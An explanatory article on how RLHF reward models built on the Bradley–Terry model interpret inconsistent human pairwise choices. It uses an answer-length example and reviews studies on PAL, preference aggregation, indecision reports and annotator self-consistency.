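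The simulation used a single noise model and items with scores, where a higher score is always better. For the taster, the same rule would select B–C and A–D, the two pairs closest to an even split. These pairs locate the mean well but give the largest standard error for the spread, 0.74.

Adaptive selection does not always help, even for scores. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) tested a method that keeps comparing items until their confidence intervals no longer overlap. On two datasets, the method was hardly more accurate than counting wins in the same number of comparisons. Many pairs remained unresolved, and the method was harder to run in parallel.

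In simulations, the search method in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) performed about as well as an older one when noise was very low and clearly better when it was higher, though the older method was not built for the same noise model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used recorded preferences from Anthropic's HH dataset, in batches of 50 pairs. The study's proposed method led throughout. Choosing the pairs the current model was least certain about started slowly but eventually performed about as well, while a D-optimal design fixed in advance did well early on and then stalled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cautions that researchers have not fully studied how well the Fisher-information approximations behind such designs work for large neural networks.

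In these studies, the methods that treat each answer as evidence rather than proof handle noise best. None of the studies tests whether these methods can also handle a person who changes their mind. In the HH data, for example, each pair has one fixed label, so asking again would always return the same answer.

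## What reward models infer from inconsistent human choices

To make a chatbot give answers that people like, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They train a *reward model* on these choices to score answers, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts choices from these scores and doesn't explicitly represent an ideal point that moves.

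### How a reward model learns

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) in three stages. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences, and the developer then fine-tunes the language model to maximize reward.

The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. As in any Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first to the second.

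Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The push is stronger when the model assigned the choice a lower probability.

In the running example, the scale is the number of sentences of explanation in an answer. Four answers contain 0, 2, 5 and 9 of these sentences and are otherwise alike. A user's ideal length varies between occasions with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so they choose 5 over 2 in 63.1% of comparisons. If both answers start with the same score, training first raises the score of 5 above that of 2, because the user chooses 5 more often. As the difference grows, the model gives a higher probability to the choice of 5, so each choice of 5 widens the difference less and each choice of 2 narrows it more. These effects balance at a difference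 of 0.54, where the model predicts that the user will choose 5 in 63.1% of comparisons.

In the last stage, the developer rewards the language model for high scores but penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the known solution to this problem. The adjusted model produces answer y with a probability proportional to

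π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the probability under the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. If two answers were equally likely before, a score difference of 0.54 makes the better one 1.7 times as likely when β is 1, and about 9 times as likely when β is 0.25. A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), adjusts the language model from the choices without training a separate reward model, but it normally makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

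### Four causes, one score difference

The score difference of 0.54 reflects how often people chose each answer, and at least four situations could produce it:

- The user's ideal length moves, as in the example.
- The user's ideal length stays at 4, but they compare the two answers with evaluation noise of τ = 4.5.
- The user always prefers 5 to 2 but picks the wrong answer 36.9% of the time.
- The choices come from many users, of whom 63.1% always prefer 5 and the rest always prefer 2.

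Each situation calls for a different response. The user who makes slips should always get 5 rather than 2. If users disagree, the developer could give each of them a different length. If the ideal length moves, the chatbot could look for signs of what the user wants this time. The reward model treats all four situations as a weak preference for 5, although the user may care a lot about the length each time.

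Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices sometimes reflect a weak preference. If someone chooses one answer in 75% of contexts because different considerations come to mind, training on that figure is defensible. They object to applying the same model to people who have no opinion or whose choices depend on wording or order, because the reward model should not learn those patterns.

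### The Bradley–Terry misfit in the example

With more than two answers, the Bradley–Terry model can also get the user's choice probabilities wrong. The log-odds of choosing 2 over 0 are 3.76, and those of choosing 5 over 2 are 0.54. Since score differences add up, the model requires log-odds of 4.30 for 5 over 0, or a probability of 98.7%. The user's actual log-odds are only 1.67, or a probability of 84.1%. This gap reflects the same violation of strong stochastic transitivity as before.

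Training has to compromise. If every pair occurs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for length 0, 1.94 for 2, 2.34 for 5 and −0.40 for 9. They lead to these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share choosing the first | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 over 0 | .977 | .874 |
| 5 over 2 | .631 | .598 |
| 5 over 0 | .841 | .912 |
| 0 over 9 | .631 | .598 |
| 2 over 9 | .841 | .912 |
| 5 over 9 | .977 | .939 |

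The scores rank the lengths correctly, since 5, 2, 0, 9 is also their order of distance from the mean ideal length. But the model underestimates how often the user chooses 2 over 0, and overestimates how often they choose 5 over 0. More data would not help, because these are the best scores even for an unlimited number of choices.

A reward model also fits badly if it can only represent a straight line, where each extra sentence changes the reward by the same amount. If the developer fits such a line only to comparisons among 0, 2 and 5 sentences, the reward rises by 0.39 per sentence. The model then predicts that the user will choose 9 sentences over 5 in 83% of comparisons, but the user does so in only 2%. A chatbot optimised for this reward would keep adding sentences, because the reward keeps rising with length. If the developer adds comparisons with 9 sentences, the line slopes slightly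 downwards and the best length becomes 0.

The second misfit comes from modeling the reward as a straight line, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not require. If the reward instead falls with the squared distance from a learned best length, the fit to all six pairs puts the peak at 4.3, close to the user's mean of 4. A neural network can also learn such a peak, provided that the training data include answers on both sides of it. The first misfit remains even with a curved reward, because the formula requires log-odds to add up for any set of scores.

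### What should the chatbot aim at?

Even a developer who knew the user's whole ideal-point distribution would still have to choose a target. If the chatbot always gives an answer of length x, the expected squared distance from the user's ideal is

σ² + (x − μ)².

The mean, μ, minimises the expected squared distance, and the remaining σ² results from giving the same length every time. In the example, the expected squared distance is 2.25 at length 4, 3.25 at length 5 and 6.25 at length 2. In a paired comparison, the user is at least as likely to choose the *median* as any other length. For a normal distribution, the mean and median are equal, so the developer does not have to choose between them.

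They can be far apart for a user with two ideals. Suppose a user wants 2 sentences when looking something up, which is 60% of the time, and 8 when studying. The mean is 4.4 and the median is 2. An answer of 4.4 sentences (on average, say) is never what this user wants, while an answer of 2 is perfect for looking things up and 6 sentences too short for studying. The two targets and the Bradley–Terry model rank the four lengths differently:

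| Criterion | Ranking of the four lengths |
|---|---|
| Expected squared distance | 5, 2, 0, 9 |
| Majority of the user's choices | 2, 0, 5, 9 |
| Bradley–Terry scores, all pairs equally frequent | 2, 5, then 0 and 9 tied |

The Bradley–Terry scores rank 5 above 0, although the user chooses 0 over 5 in 60% of comparisons. When all pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores rank options by their total share of wins. Option 5 has a larger share than 0 because it wins more often against 2 than 0 does.

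No single answer length suits this user, but a reward model takes the prompt as input along with the answer. If the prompts show whether the user is studying, the model can learn a separate ideal length for each purpose. If the user types the same words in both cases, the model will average over the two, and the chatbot would do better to ask whether the user is studying.

### PAL: ideal points for users who differ

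Some researchers have brought Coombs's ideal points into reward modelling to represent differences between users. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a user is more likely to prefer the answer closer to their ideal point, and that this probability rises with the difference between the two squared distances. The positions come from a *representation*, the list of numbers a neural network uses to encode a text or image. Distances between these lists may not match what people care about, so PAL also learns a transformation that makes them match better.

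Learning a separate ideal point for every user would take too many answers. PAL therefore learns a few *prototypes*, which all users share, and represents each user's ideal point as a weighted average of them. If the prototypes are at lengths 2 and 8, a user with weights of two thirds and one third has an ideal length of 4. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes and the transformation fixed and learns only the weights.

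In the first version, Model A, each user has one fixed ideal point. In the second, Model B, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the model could serve a user with two ideals if the prompts showed which one applied. Model B also measures closeness by the angle between the ideal point and the answer instead of the distance.

PAL did well when the researchers had built differences between users into the data. In one test, they added colour filters to pictures to create two groups with different tastes. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a model that assumed everyone had the same taste. In another test, simulated users had different interests, and its accuracy approached 100% once PAL had enough prototypes and enough answers from each user.

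The gain from using more prototypes disappeared in a real dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. PAL predicted 59.3% of known users' choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. An earlier personalised model reached 61.7%, but it required fine-tuning a model with 6 billion parameters, while PAL trained only 594,000 parameters on top of an existing text encoder.

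PAL matched or slightly beat a much larger reward model on real choices between pictures. This shows that PAL is efficient, but it is little evidence of whether users differ. Chen and colleagues suspect that the datasets contain little disagreement to learn from, because their creators gave annotators strict criteria and sometimes kept only those who agreed with them. In the picture data, different users who labelled the same pair agreed 94% of the time.

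Both versions of PAL assume that a user has the same ideal point each time they see the same prompt. If the user compares the same two answers twice and chooses differently, PAL has to treat the difference as noise. For a single user and a single scale, Model A with a logistic curve is the same as the reward with the peak at 4.3. It estimates roughly the right centre for the user whose ideal length moves, but predicts that they choose 2 over 0 in only 85% of comparisons instead of 98%. It also has no parameter for how much the ideal varies.

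*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reimplements PAL with a simpler reward, the scalar product of the answer's position and the user's ideal point. This can remove the reward's peak. Unless all the position vectors have the same length, moving an answer further out in the same direction can always increase its reward, as with the reward that rose steadily with the number of sentences. The original Model B avoids this by normalising the vectors.

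### Learning from people with different preferences

If a developer wants one chatbot for everybody, the reward has to combine different preferences. Shirali and colleagues study users of several types, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward. Choices reveal only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of a type's scores would not change the data. The way the types are combined should therefore not depend on such constants. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards meet this requirement. If every person counts equally, the result is the average reward. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type does not meet the requirement, because which type is worst off depends on the constants.

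With unlimited data, DPO and a standard reward model both rank answers by their *Borda count*, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Neither maximises the average reward, because the Borda count depends on how often each answer wins, not on how much the choice matters to each person.

In one example, three equally large groups judge summaries. The first group gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But people choose a medium summary over a short one in 50.3% of comparisons, and over a long one equally often. Direct preference optimization therefore ranks medium summaries first, although no group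 likes them strongly.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another example, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% of the data reverses the ranking of the other two.

One person with a moving ideal point can cause the same problem. The user in the example chooses an answer of length 5 over one of length 2 in 63% of comparisons. Suppose that 55% of the answers in the training data have length 0, 20% have length 2, 20% have length 5 and 5% have length 9. The reward model then ranks 2 above 5, because most comparisons are with 0, and the user chooses 2 over 0 more consistently than 5 over 0. If the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, the mix of answers could not change the order.

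Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous choices, however many there are. They then ask how much knowledge about the annotators would help:

- If each choice comes with a second choice by the same person, the developer can make an approximate correction to DPO.
- If every type of user judges every pair, there is a training objective for direct methods that finds the best policy in the limit, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. No such objective can use the other pairs.
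- Training a separate reward model for each type avoids this waste, at a higher cost in computation and storage.

The first result treats each person's reward as fixed, but a person's second answer also reflects any change in their ideal since the first, as with the pooled choices of lemonade. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that information on who gave which answer is often missing, so even the first step can be difficult.

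Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of an answer's features creates further problems. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that such a reward, fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, can rank answer b above answer a even if every person prefers a. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the pairs, and a better fit on other pairs can outweigh a unanimous preference. The fitted reward can also depart from the majority's ranking even when a weighted sum could have reproduced it.

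### When a person cannot decide

A person may also answer inconsistently because they want two things at the same time. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who judges by several priorities. For each comparison, the model totals the evidence for each option separately. If both totals are low, the person is *indifferent*. If both are high and nearly equal, the person is in *conflict*. For example, someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, while someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers is in conflict.

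A score model keeps only the difference between two answers' total scores. If a user's wish for brevity adds 0.40 to the score of a two-sentence answer, and their wish for completeness adds 0.35 to the score of a five-sentence answer, the scores differ by 0.05, as they could for two almost identical answers.

Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose anyway. In each decision, a rule picks one of five candidates, who differ in five features, and the learner tries to find out how much weight the person gives to each feature. The learner assumed Bradley–Terry choices. The simulated people followed this model when they had a clear preference but not when they were undecided. The table gives the resulting loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst candidates:

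| What undecided people did | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that favoured one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers did little damage in typical decisions but could do a lot in rare ones. The estimated weights were also off by 14–24% of the largest possible error, which would matter to anyone who wanted to read them as a description of the person's values.

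The second set of simulations allowed people to report that they could not decide. With a moderate amount of indecision, the learner that used these reports had an error in the weights of less than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2, after about 25 questions, and 0.014 after 100. A learner that forced a choice still had an error of 0.16, even though its simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Throwing away the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34. Having people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference. Forced choices did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

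Unfolding explains the gain. Suppose the user whose ideal length varies says "I can't decide" whenever the two answers' distances from the ideal differ by less than 1 sentence. Choosing 5 over 2 then means only that the ideal is above 4, but "I can't decide" places it between 3 and 4. Over many occasions, the user would choose 2 about 25% of the time, be undecided 25% of the time and choose 5 half the time. A researcher who knew the threshold could calculate both the mean of 4 and the standard deviation of 1.5 from this single pair, which is impossible with forced choices.

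Reports of indecision could also help to distinguish conflict from vacillation, since both could produce the same forced choices. A user in conflict might report indecision every time they see the pair, while one whose ideal moves between 1 and 8 would be sure of their answer each time but give a different one later.

Real people may not use the extra option as the simulated people did. Flanigan and Si warn that people could choose it to save effort, and that the benefit may be smaller when the learner doesn't tailor its questions. Researchers can also observe some signs of indecision without asking people to report it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read the answers they compare, annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often.

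A more basic limit concerns priorities that apply to a decision rule as a whole, such as not harming one group more than another. How such a priority applies to one case depends on all the others. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal some of these priorities, even if people can report indecision.

### How often annotators repeat their own judgments

How much any of this matters in practice depends on how often people judge the same AI outputs differently a second time. Few datasets contain the necessary repeats. One direct measurement comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

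| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If a person's answers are independent, 68% agreement means they choose one answer about 80% of the time. A person with a fixed preference who makes a mistake in 20% of answers would produce the same figure. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some disagreements may not be reversals. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 79%. The difference between slight and strong preferences could also be due to chance.

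The researchers then tested their reward model only on pairs for which people had a strong preference. It correctly predicted 72.8% of these choices for people it had not seen in training. When people judged pairs again, they repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences, so their inconsistency may account for much of the model's error. But the comparison is rough, because a repeat judgment of "about the same" counts against the person, while the model was never tested against such judgments.

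Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in two existing datasets in which people rated answers instead of choosing between them. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, they found 683 cases where the same annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A change in the person's ideal point is unlikely to explain this, and they probably had no real opinion about a greeting.

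In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. They never saw the same prompt twice, but when they rated two prompts with the same meaning and different wording, their ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and excluding them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just noise that averages out, but they leave open whether excluding these annotators would improve a reward model. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings could partly be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

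Agreement between annotators does not show how consistent each person is. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite agreement of 66% and 63% between people in two well-known sets of comparisons, which is similar to the 68% above. Two people with identical preferences, who each choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, will agree with one another 68% of the time. Two people with different tastes could agree just as often even if neither ever varied in their choices.

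Feng and colleagues also report an inconsistency of 0.332 for human judges on complex tasks, which is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the answers appear in the opposite order. This measures how consistent each person is only if the same person judges both orders, and even then it includes any effect of the answers' position.

Annotators can agree with themselves much more than with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were. Their ratings were highly stable when they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order. Agreement between annotators was much lower, at 0.37 for overall similarity on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Stable similarity ratings do not imply stable preferences, since a person can give two answers the same similarity rating each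 time but change which one they prefer.

Some developers may repeat pairs to check whether annotators are doing their job. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving an annotator some of the same pairs twice and comparing the two labels, on the assumption that a committed annotator will rarely disagree with themselves. The user whose ideal length moves would often fail this check on 2 and 5 even when paying full attention, so it would be fairer to use pairs with an obvious answer.
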